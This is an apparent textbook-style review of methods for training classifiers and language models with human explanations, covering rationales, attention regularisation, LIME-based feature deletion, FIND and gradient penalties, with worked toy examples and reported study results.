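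With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, the method improved accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points over the same classifier without rationales. Contrast examples improved a support vector machine by 1 to 3 points on the same data. Results were usually best when φ came from the annotator who had marked the reviews. With more data, the method remained more accurate than contrast examples, though the difference was not significant at several training sizes. Zaidan and Eisner say that the method could improve any classifier because it only adds a term to the training objective, but that term needs weights that show how strongly each feature supports a class, and a random forest has no such weights.

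### Rationales without annotators

If rationales mainly tell a classifier which words express an opinion, existing software may be able to supply them. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, used OpinionFinder, a program that finds positive and negative phrases. They treated every sentence whose overall sentiment matched the review's label as a rationale, and trained with contrast examples on the same film reviews. Accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.61% with human rationales and 88.56% with no rationales. Using a list of positive and negative words instead of OpinionFinder gave 91.39%, and combining human and automatic rationales gave 92.50%.

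The automatic rationales overlapped only partly with the human highlights, with an F1 score of 0.495. Even randomly chosen sentences raised accuracy to 90.00%, nearly half of the gain from human rationales, so some of the improvement in the film-review experiments didn't depend on a person identifying the right evidence. On reviews of books, DVDs and videos, random sentences worked about as well as the other automatic methods, probably because most sentences in a short product review express an opinion.

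Human rationales can also mislead a classifier that weighs words one at a time. An annotator correctly marked "impossible to hate" as praise, while OpinionFinder left the phrase out. But a contrast example made from the phrase pushes the classifier to treat "impossible" and "hate" as positive words.

These results depend on the subject. Researchers had already built dictionaries of opinion words, but no comparable resource exists for most specialised tasks. Language models can supply rationales for a wider range of tasks. Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight models to mark the evidence for their own answers, and on English sentences from film reviews, agreement with people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 (Cohen's kappa). But if the model being corrected relies on a bad feature and marks it as evidence, training on that rationale would reinforce the fault.

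### Pulling a network's attention towards the evidence

Many neural networks for text use attention, a set of weights that determine how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributes when the network combines the tokens. The weights add up to 1, and researchers often treat them as an explanation of the prediction. Attention regularisation adds a term to the training loss that grows as these weights move away from the tokens a person has marked.

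*Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) gives a simple version. The target attention A* gives 1/d to each of the *d* marked tokens and 0 to the rest, and training minimises

L = L_label + λ · KL(A* ‖ A),

where A is the network's attention and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in generalized expectation. The weight λ was 4. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses the squared difference between attention and the marks instead, and applies it only to posts labelled offensive or hateful. A harmless post has no particular passage that makes it harmless.

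Suppose a network assigns an attention of 0.25 to "puck" and 0.75 to "host" in post B, and the user has marked "puck". The divergence is ln(1/0.25) = 1.386 nats. If training raises the attention on "puck" to 0.9, the divergence falls to 0.105, and the attention on "host" can be at most 0.1. Unlike the contrast constraint, this loss therefore acts on the bad feature as well as the good one.

But a network with several layers mixes information between positions, so by the last layer the position of "puck" may already carry information about "host". Removing "host" could therefore change the prediction even when attention on that word is low. A penalty on input gradients, like the one Ross and colleagues used, constrains the input's effect more directly.

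In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges rated explanations from a network trained with attention regularisation above those from a network with ordinary attention. But a network could get such ratings by highlighting the right words while still relying on others for its predictions.

When annotators disagree, the training target is usually the majority vote. Muscato and colleagues compared this with soft targets, which preserve the proportion of annotators who chose each label and marked each token. With one form of the attention loss, soft targets lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 68.4% on the English hate-speech posts and raised it from 90.4% to 90.9% on the Portuguese comments. Soft targets also brought the models' probabilities closer to the spread of annotators' labels in both languages. The researchers used only one random seed, so accuracy differences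 of a point or less may be chance.

### Which tasks and models benefit

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested attention regularisation on six data sets and four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. The data sets covered sentiment, hate speech, logical relations between sentences, arguments, names and grammatical phrases. The researchers divided them into 14 tasks and trained every model three times on each, with and without rationales.

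The average score improved on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. Most of the improvements for BERT, which processes text in both directions, were small but consistent across runs. None of the improvements for GPT-Neo, which processes text from left to right, were consistent.

The clearest success was BERT's recognition of arguments on topics absent from its training data. Its F1 score rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.81 it achieved on familiar topics without rationales. Rationales should help with new topics because they mark the words that make the argument, whereas argument classifiers tend to learn vocabulary specific to the topics they were trained on. Yet the other three models became 3% to 7% worse on the same task. The largest relative gain was 22%, for ModernBERT on hate speech, but that model was weak to begin with and reached an F1 score of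 only about 0.61, below the 0.66 that BERT reached without rationales.

The results also depended on how the researchers combined several people's marks. On hate speech, rationales that included every word anyone marked helped all four models at least as much as rationales that kept only the words everyone marked, perhaps because requiring unanimity discards too much. However, Muscato and colleagues found that including every marked word gave slightly lower accuracy than a majority vote.

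Before collecting thousands of rationales, a developer would like to know whether they will help. One candidate measure is sufficiency, the change in the model's confidence when it sees only the rationale:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(rationale alone),

where f is the probability of the correct label. A value of zero means that the rationale supports the label as well as the whole text does. A higher value means that the rest of the text contributes.

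For post B the sufficiency of "puck" is 0.953 − 0.731 = 0.222. This equals the occlusion attribution of "host", because keeping only the rationale means removing everything else. "Puck" looks like incomplete evidence by this measure only because the model relies on the mail server. Sufficiency therefore depends on the model's faults as much as on the quality of the rationale.

Kamp and colleagues found no reliable link between sufficiency and the benefit of training on rationales. For BERT, data sets with more sufficient rationales tended to benefit more (a correlation of −0.49), but with only six data sets this could easily be chance. On individual examples, predictions were more often correct where the context contributed most, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They proposed calling sufficiency "contextual impact" instead.

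*What to Learn, and How* (2021) uses a related test to select rationales. It checks whether a model can give the right answer from the rationale alone, and gives less weight in training to rationales that fail. The method makes three other changes, including marking whole sentences instead of separate words. Kamp and colleagues summarise its results as accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks. Checking for a correct answer is less sensitive to the context than measuring a change in confidence. In the toy model, "puck" alone still gives the label "hockey", so this test would keep the rationale.

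### When an explanation adds something new

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, suggest a reason the benefits vary so much. A language model pretrained on a large amount of text may already contain the information an explanation would provide, or be able to infer it from the input.

They distinguish three uses of explanations: as targets that a model learns to produce, as additional inputs, and as priors that constrain the model's parameters. Contrast examples and attention regularisation are priors. In the studies they reviewed, training models to produce written explanations had not improved accuracy, so they concentrated on inputs.

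A synthetic task was used to control what the model knew. Each example is a list of 20 integers, and its label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another, such as whether there are more 80s than 40s. The first integer identifies two pairs of numbers that might matter, and the second determines which pair to count. The explanation gives the two pairs. The training set had 500 different first integers with ten examples each, so it was difficult to memorise every pair from the labels alone. For each new example, the system retrieved explanations of similar training examples and gave them to the model. The model's accuracy exceeded 95%, compared with less than 65% for models without explanations.

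The same approach gave no improvement on three existing data sets of human explanations. Hase and Bansal had identified six conditions for success from the artificial task, and they concluded that the real data must fail to meet at least one. They also tested whether explanations could lead a model to use the feature that determined the label instead of one that was only correlated with it. This worked only in a narrow range of situations, which is discouraging for using such explanations against spurious features.

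Their account fits the earlier results fairly well. The 2007 support vector machine had no prior training on English, so it could learn that "enchanting" is praise when an annotator highlighted the word. A pretrained model has usually learned this already. However, it can't learn from general pretraining that a user objects to a correlation in a particular collection, so rationales can still be informative there.

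### Training on written rationales

A written rationale explains in sentences why an example has its label. Developers usually train a language model to write the rationale as well as the answer. Two large studies from 2025 used rationales written by another language model, so they measure the value of explanations as training data rather than the value of human corrections.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on 18 tasks. They used rationales written by GPT-3.5, keeping only those that led to the correct answer. Training with rationales gave lower accuracy than training on labels alone on 11 of the tasks. Rationales helped most in mathematics, where accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four data sets. They also improved calibration, how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, on 12 tasks.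 Rationales tended to help more on tasks that were harder for the model, which would make sense if easy examples leave little to explain.

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as classifying topics and detecting a writer's stance. They collected 34 Chinese data sets with about 250,000 rationales and compared several ways of training on them. The table gives the average score on five tasks for models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

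| Training method | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale before the label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label before the rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Labels and rationales as separate examples, with a shared loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Labels and rationales with separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Training on rationales and labels consistently beat training on labels alone only when the two had separate losses. The usual loss is an average over all tokens, so if a label has one token and its rationale has 99, the label accounts for 1% of the loss. Shi and colleagues averaged over the label tokens and the rationale tokens separately, then added the two averages. Zaidan and Eisner had the same problem with their highlights in 2008 and used much the same remedy.

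The benefit was more noticeable on kinds of task the model hadn't trained on. On stance detection, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.4 after training on labels and rationales from other tasks, and 87.0 after training on the labels alone. A 72-billion-parameter model without either kind of training scored 89.2.

Writing out the reasoning before answering also did less harm in larger models. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the lower scores in the table are weak evidence of how the largest current models would respond.

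### Reasons attached to preferences

Some tasks have no correct label, so people give feedback by choosing the better of two results. A reward model learns from these choices to give the preferred result a higher score. But someone may prefer a robot's path because it is shorter or because it keeps away from obstacles, and the choice alone doesn't reveal which.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected the reasons too. In a simulation of off-road navigation, a person compared two clips of a robot heading for the same goal, chose one, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The data set had 350 comparisons. The reward model adds up its scores for the steps in each clip to get totals R_A and R_B, and predicts the choice by

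P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))).

A second output of the same network predicts the reasons. The full training loss is

L = L_preference + 0.2 · L_reason + 0.001 · L_regularisation,

where the last term penalises large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next. The researchers then trained the robot's controller on the ordinary task reward plus the learned reward, multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2.

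Three people judged the resulting paths without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the percentage of judgments that favoured each method and the percentage of runs in which the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Reward model trained on | Favoured (0.1) | Favoured (0.2) | Success (0.1) | Success (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 33.1 | 23.1 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
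| Preferences and reasons | 65.4 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Preferences with regularisation | 68.3 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Preferences and reasons with regularisation | 67.2 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 73.3 |

Adding reasons to preferences roughly doubled or tripled the ratings, but regularisation, which needs no extra feedback, did at least as well. With regularisation in place, adding reasons made no clear difference to the ratings, and it increased success at one weight of the learned reward but reduced it at the other. The full method kept the robot farthest from obstacles at both weights, though at the lower weight the difference was well within the variation between runs.

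The design may limit what the network can learn from the reasons. The network predicts them from an internal summary of the clip that it also uses to compute the reward, so training on the reasons can influence which properties the summary records. But the loss doesn't connect a given reason to the matching part of the reward. If a person prefers a path for its safe clearance, the network can predict that reason correctly and still reward the path for being short.

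## Removing bad features after reading explanations

Most methods that learn from feature labels or rationales need a particular kind of model, but deleting a bad feature requires only retraining. Developers remove the feature from the training data and from every later input, then train the same kind of model again. Finding the feature is harder. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to help people find bad features with any classifier.

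### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME describes an input in terms a person can understand, even if the model uses different features. It represents a text as a list of the words present and a photograph as a set of superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.

LIME first makes thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of words removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then gives each copy *z* a weight that depends on its distance D from the original *x*:

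π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

For text, D is the cosine distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the copies get less similar. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the outputs of the real model f by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where g can use at most K words. A technique called the lasso, which pushes weak weights to zero, selects the K words, and a least-squares fit sets their weights. These weights are the explanation.

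Post B contains two words in the toy classifier's vocabulary, so it has only four possible copies. The table uses σ = 0.5 and sets the empty post's distance to 1.

| Words kept | P(hockey) | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| puck, host | 0.953 | 0 | 1 |
| host | 0.881 | 0.293 | 0.71 |
| puck | 0.731 | 0.293 | 0.71 |
| none | 0.500 | 1 | 0.02 |

If each copy occurs once, the fit gives "host" a weight of 0.228 and "puck" a weight of 0.078, close to the occlusion values of 0.222 and 0.072. With a very large σ, all four copies would count equally, and the weights would be 0.301 and 0.151. The word "host" would then look about twice as important as "puck" instead of about three times, although the model is the same.

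Ribeiro's dissertation, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), tests whether LIME finds the features a model uses. The test involved training product-review classifiers that used at most ten words for any review. For a decision tree trained on book reviews, LIME recovered 97% of these words. A simpler method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, recovered 37%. Removing one word often has no effect on a decision tree's prediction, so a method that tests words one at a time can miss words the model uses.

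LIME's list of image patches can't explain why a model would classify every sepia photograph as "retro", because no single patch is responsible. Its linear fit can also be poor if the model's behaviour is complicated even close to the input, but LIME can measure how well the fit matches the model's outputs and show the user the result.

### Choosing which predictions to show

A user has time to read perhaps ten explanations out of thousands. A random selection would often repeat the same few words and miss others. LIME therefore includes a procedure called submodular pick, which chooses a small set of examples whose explanations together cover the important words.

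It starts by explaining every example. If W_ij is the absolute weight of word *j* in the explanation of example *i*, the importance of the word is

I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij),

and the coverage of a set of examples is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. A word counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. The procedure adds examples one at a time, always taking the one that increases coverage the most, until it reaches the number the user is willing to read. Finding the best possible set would take too long for a large collection, but this shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage.

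Suppose LIME has explained four posts and, for simplicity, every word in an explanation has a weight of 1. The explanations of the first two posts contain "host" and "puck", the third contains "host" and "inning", and the fourth contains only "inning". "Host" has an importance of √3, or 1.73, and the other two words have 1.41 each. If the procedure starts with the first post, the second adds nothing, while the third adds 1.41 for "inning". The user then sees all three words by reading two posts.

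Ribeiro and his co-authors asked crowd workers to compare two newsgroup classifiers and choose the one that would work better on new data. Each condition had 100 workers, and each worker saw explanations for six documents. When the documents were chosen by submodular pick and explained with LIME, 89% of workers made the right choice. When the documents were chosen at random and explained with a simpler method, 68% did.

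Like feature labels, the procedure relies on features that mean the same thing in every example, so it is hard to apply to photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in their position paper, and a similar one with tables of measurements, where every row has a value for every feature.

### Crowd workers clean a classifier

The main test of removing features used the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. To measure how well a classifier would do outside the newsgroups, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. A support vector machine trained on the posts classified 94.0% of the newsgroup test posts correctly but only 57.3% of the web pages, not much better than guessing. When the researchers themselves removed many of the bad features and retrained it, accuracy rose to 69.0% on the web pages and fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup test posts. A developer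 who compared only the newsgroup scores would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

Next, they gave the original classifier to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no training in machine learning, and they didn't know that the web pages existed. Each saw ten posts, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues later built a public demonstration of the task, in which users clicked on words to strike them out and got a score on a hidden set of documents.

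Ten workers took part in the first round. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked. They showed each of the ten classifiers to five more workers, which led to 50 classifiers, and a third round led to 250.

The cleaned classifiers were, on average, more accurate on the web pages than the uncleaned one, and the gain was larger when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. Ribeiro and colleagues show the gain only in a graph and don't state the final accuracy. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds on the path to each final classifier took just under 11 minutes. Workers removed about 200 words per path with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. When an early worker chose badly, later workers tended to make up for it.

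The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of an average of 200 words selected for removal with submodular pick, at least half of the workers selected 174, and all of them selected 68. This agreement is encouraging, but "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with atheism, and bad features in medical records would be harder to recognise. The experiment had no group that deleted words from a plain list without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

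No step in this loop depends on the type of model, so the loop would also work on a random forest if the developers could remove the words before the model processed the text.

### When another feature takes over

Deleting "host" corrects the toy classifier's mistake on post A as long as no other word carries the same information. Suppose the header also contains the word "relay", which occurs in exactly the same posts as "host". Training with a small penalty on large weights then splits the weight of 2.0 evenly between the two words. If a user deletes "host", retraining gives "relay" about the full 2.0, because its column in the data is identical to the deleted one.

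| | Weight of host | Weight of relay | P(hockey), post A | P(hockey), post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both words | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Host deleted, no retraining | none | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Host deleted, then retrained | none | 2.0 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Both deleted, other weights unchanged | none | none | 0.269 | 0.731 |

The model misclassifies post A again, with the same probability as before, so the deletion did not help. "Relay" is now a proxy, a feature that carries the information of a deleted one.

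The second word also makes the original fault harder to see. Removing "host" from post A now lowers the probability by 0.231 instead of 0.462, because "relay" is still there. An explanation that splits the effect among ten header words might rank none of them near the top.

Real newsgroup posts have such proxies. Even with the headers removed, the support vector machine relied on the names of frequent posters. Repeating the loop helps because retraining doubles the weight of "relay", which makes it more likely to appear in the next explanation. Users therefore need to read new explanations after each round and may have to delete several features before the classifier improves.

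### Disabling the features a network has learned

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people delete features that a neural network has learned, rather than individual words. It uses convolutional networks, which scan a text with 30 filters that respond to phrases of two to four words. Each filter's strongest response becomes one learned feature, and the final layer gives that feature a weight for each class.

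FIND shows each learned feature as a word cloud of the phrases from the training texts that activated its filter, with stronger phrases in larger type. People say which class the cloud suggests, or that it suggests neither. If the majority's answer doesn't match the class that the network uses the feature to support, FIND disables it. The network computes its probabilities as

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b),

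where f contains the 30 feature values, W their weights and b a constant for each class. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Q is a table of ones the same size as W, and the symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by the matching entry. To disable a feature, FIND sets its column in Q to zero. It then retrains the final layer on the original data but leaves the filters unchanged. Retraining can move weight to other features that the network already has, but it can't create a new filter to replace the one that the users disabled.

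The researchers first checked whether people could judge these word clouds. They trained networks on 500 restaurant reviews and ranked the features by the scores crowd workers gave them. Disabling the ten best features lowered the macro F1 score (the average F1 over the classes) from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst raised it to 0.743. The rankings were less useful for bidirectional LSTMs, a different type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. Disabling the middle ten features of these networks did more harm than disabling the top ten, probably because the word clouds didn't represent the features accurately.

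For the atheism and Christianity posts, the workers' answers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. Many of the words that had indicated atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". The macro F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages collected by Ribeiro and colleagues. Both studies found the same trade-off between accuracy in the original collection and accuracy outside it.

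The effect was much smaller for sentiment in clothing reviews, where most features were already relevant. The workers disabled six features, including one that responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old". Parents often write this in positive reviews, but it doesn't express an opinion. On music reviews, the score rose only from 0.695 to 0.701.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried to reduce gender bias in a network that classified short biographies as surgeons' or nurses'. They measured how far the error rates for texts mentioning men and for texts mentioning women each differed from the overall rates, and added the two differences. The crowd's choices reduced this sum from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. The macro F1 score fell from 0.950 to 0.934.

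On a collection of abusive and ordinary posts, however, the crowd's choices increased the bias, raising the sum for false positives from 0.232 to 0.303. Many filters responded both to abuse and to words for women, as in "these girls are terrible", and most workers judged such features relevant. One annotator then disabled the 18 of 30 features that involved gendered words. This reduced the sum to 0.205, but it also discarded the useful part of the mixed features, and the macro F1 score fell from 0.783 to 0.743.

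FIND's instructions are also less general than word deletion, because they apply to only one network. The workload grows with the number of features. BERT's base version has 768 before its final layer, and people would have to inspect a word cloud for each one. Ablation extends the idea of disabling features to language models by setting an internal unit or direction to zero or to its average.

### Why deletion can lower accuracy

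Deleting a spurious feature can harm a model even if the remaining features fully determine the answer. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and deleting a feature can change which set training produces, sometimes to a worse one.

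Their proof concerns linear regression without noise, in which training chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data exactly. In the simplest case, the target and the spurious feature both depend on two proper features, z₁ and z₂:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂  and  s = z₁ + αz₂.

The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Since z₂ is zero, the data contain no evidence about its weight.

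Without *s*, training gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With *s*, it can fit the example by giving z₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. The prediction is then

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The model in effect has a weight of α for z₂, a feature that did not vary in the training data. The true weight is 2, so the model with *s* is more accurate whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, an input with z₁ = z₂ = 1 has a true value of 4. If α is 1.5, the model with *s* predicts 3.5, and the model without it predicts 2. If α is −1, the model with *s* predicts 1, so deleting *s* improves the prediction to 2.

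Adding a third proper feature, z₃, shows why the effect differs between groups. Suppose its true weight is also 2, its value in the training example is zero, and *s* = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model with *s* gives z₂ the correct weight of 2 but z₃ a weight of −2. Without *s*, both weights are 0. Deleting *s* therefore increases the error for people who differ from the training example mainly in z₂ and reduces it for those who differ mainly in z₃.

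The general theorem compares the directions in which the training data vary with those in which they don't. Deleting the spurious feature increases the error for a group if the feature and the target are related in the same way in both sets of directions, as long as the weight on the feature is not too large. One can't learn from the data how they are related in directions in which the data don't vary. Khani and Liang prove that deletion can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features, even when the data set is balanced so that the spurious feature is independent of the label.

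They found the same pattern in a small neural network trained on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities. The network predicted whether the person was wearing lipstick, and a separate input recorded whether the person was wearing earrings. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without that input. The last column shows the effect of self-training, the researchers' remedy.

| Wearing | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
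|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Overall accuracy fell by one percentage point, but it rose by 26 points for people wearing only earrings and fell by 11 for those wearing both. For a classifier of toxic comments, the researchers deleted 17 identity terms, such as "gay", and overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments that had contained "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless ones and fell by 40 for toxic ones.

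The theory also covers proxies that are less exact than "relay". In one example, training spreads a total weight of 2 evenly over a proper feature and two spurious ones, giving each 2/3. Deleting one spurious feature raises the other's weight to 1. In the celebrity data, a network that used both hair colour and earrings was 37.0% accurate for people wearing only earrings. Without hair colour, it relied more on earrings, and accuracy for that group fell to 33.3%.

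The researchers' remedy is self-training on unlabelled data. A developer first trains a model with the spurious feature and uses it to label many unlabelled examples. The developer then trains a second model, without the spurious feature, on these and the original labelled examples. If the models are linear and there are enough varied examples, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first. In the celebrity data, self-training recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping most of the gain for people wearing only earrings. It was less successful on toxic comments, partly because some comments are toxic about one group but not about another, and partly because some of the original labels were biased.

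Self-training works with any model that developers can retrain, but it may not satisfy the user who objected to the feature. The second model learns from predictions that depended on the spurious feature, and can reproduce that dependence through other features. In the toy case, it would learn to use "relay" to imitate the predictions that "host" had produced. Self-training is therefore safer for preserving accuracy without the feature as an input than for removing a correlation that the user considers wrong. Adding more labelled data is less risky. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the effect of deletion shrank as the training set grew.

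### When to delete

The best features to delete are artifacts of data collection, such as the mail server's name. They have no proper use, and there is no reason to expect their correlation with the label to hold in other data, so a small loss of accuracy on the original test set is a poor reason to keep them. In the celebrity experiment, the model with the earrings input was 83.5% accurate, but this fell to 66.7% when a prediction had to be correct whatever the value of that input. The model without the input scored 82.5% on both measures. Developers should therefore test the effect of a deletion on data from another source, and separately for each group it might affect.

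Deleting a feature works less well when it is hard to isolate. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After seeing explanations, 25 of 27 participants mentioned snow as a possible cue, but snow was not a separate input feature that could be deleted. Someone would have to find and mask it in every photograph, and the shape of the masked area might still reveal the correct label.

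Deletion also removes too much when a feature is legitimate in some contexts. A moderator doesn't want the word "gay" to make a comment toxic, but a classifier without access to the word will miss insults that depend on it. The same is true of "bad" in a sentiment classifier that mishandles "not bad". In these cases the user objects to how the model uses the feature, and the model needs examples that show when the feature matters and when it doesn't. Counterexamples, which change an irrelevant feature but keep the label, can help show this while leaving the word available to the model.

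## Penalising wrong explanations during training

Developers can penalise a model for relying on a feature instead of deleting the feature. Ross and colleagues introduced a training loss that does this for neural networks. A person marks the irrelevant features in each example, so a moderator could mark "gay" as irrelevant in a harmless comment but leave it unmarked in an insult. The penalty discourages reliance on marked features without ruling it out, so a useful feature marked by mistake can still affect the prediction.

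### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

For examples *n*, features *d* and classes *k*, training minimises

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk · log p_nk + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )² + λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i².

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The last term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights θ. The middle term is new, and in it A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature *d* as irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, or input gradient, is the rate at which the summed log-probabilities change with that feature. Examples without marks add nothing to the middle term, so people don't have to mark every example.

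The loss doesn't reward large gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. In many models, they should be small for examples far from the boundary between the classes.

In the toy classifier, the two log-probabilities are log *p* and log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of hockey. The gradient of their sum with respect to "host" is (1 − 2*p*) · 2.0, since 2.0 is the weight of "host". If a user marks "host" as irrelevant in both posts, the terms are:

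| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| P(hockey) | 0.731 (wrong) | 0.953 (right) |
| Cross-entropy | 1.313 | 0.049 |
| Gradient on host | −0.924 | −1.810 |
| Penalty (gradient squared) | 0.854 | 3.28 |

The penalty is largest on post B, where the label alone can't correct the model. One gradient descent step on post B's penalty, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the weight of "host" from 2.0 to 1.61.

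The same step also lowers the weight of "puck" from 1.0 to 0.93, although nobody objected to that word. This happens because the penalty shrinks as the model becomes less confident. At *p* = 0.5, the factor (1 − 2*p*) is zero, so the penalty is too, whatever the weight of "host". For example, if "inning" had a weight of −2.0, post A would score 0 and incur no penalty, even with "host" still at 2.0.

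Later variants avoid this by penalising a different gradient. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) describes GradMask, which works only for two classes. It penalises the gradient of the difference between the two classes' outputs, taken before the model converts them to probabilities. In the toy example, this difference is the score, so the gradient on "host" has size 2.0 for every post.

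Gradients of the probability itself have a related weakness, because they are close to zero when the model is confident. For "host" in post B, this gradient is only 0.090. Integrated gradients average this gradient along a path from a blank input to the actual one, which gives 0.302 for post B. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) penalises an attribution called *expected gradients*, which is a faster way to compute this kind of average.

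### Results with planted features

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on data in which they had planted a bad feature. One test used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%.

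In another test, the researchers joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements from breast cancer samples, so that either set could predict the label. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with the flower measurements marked as irrelevant, the network did almost equally well with and without them. In both tests, the researchers simulated the feedback by generating the marks from the known positions of the planted features.

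The researchers had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to switch the network from the corner rule to the other rule in the coloured images, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some marked examples. Marks can also reduce the number of labels needed. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 labelled images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

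Computing the loss requires explaining every marked example at each training step, which would be too slow with LIME. On a laptop, LIME took 2.59 seconds to explain one newsgroup post, while computing the gradient took about half a millisecond.

### Finding other reasons when nobody can mark the features

When people can't say in advance which features are bad, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models that rely on different features and letting an expert choose among them. The first model is trained with no features marked. For each example, the procedure then marks every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one, and trains a second model with these marks. It adds the second model's most important features to the marks, trains a third model, and continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

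On the coloured images, the first model used the corner rule and the second used the other rule. The third had no rule left and did no better than guessing. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits, even though nobody had marked the squares. Later models sometimes went back to using the squares. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from one model to the next, but test accuracy was unstable.

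This approach requires less of the user, who only has to recognise a good explanation. But it penalises the strongest features whether they are good or bad. If the first model already relies on the right evidence, the second has to rely on worse evidence, so someone still needs to compare the models.

### Activation maps and diseased leaves

A gradient for each pixel is hard to read, and marking individual pixels is tedious. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) instead penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer has a coarse grid whose positions still correspond to regions of the picture. Grad-CAM, a common explanation method, produces a heat map by adding up the layer's feature maps, each weighted by its average gradient.

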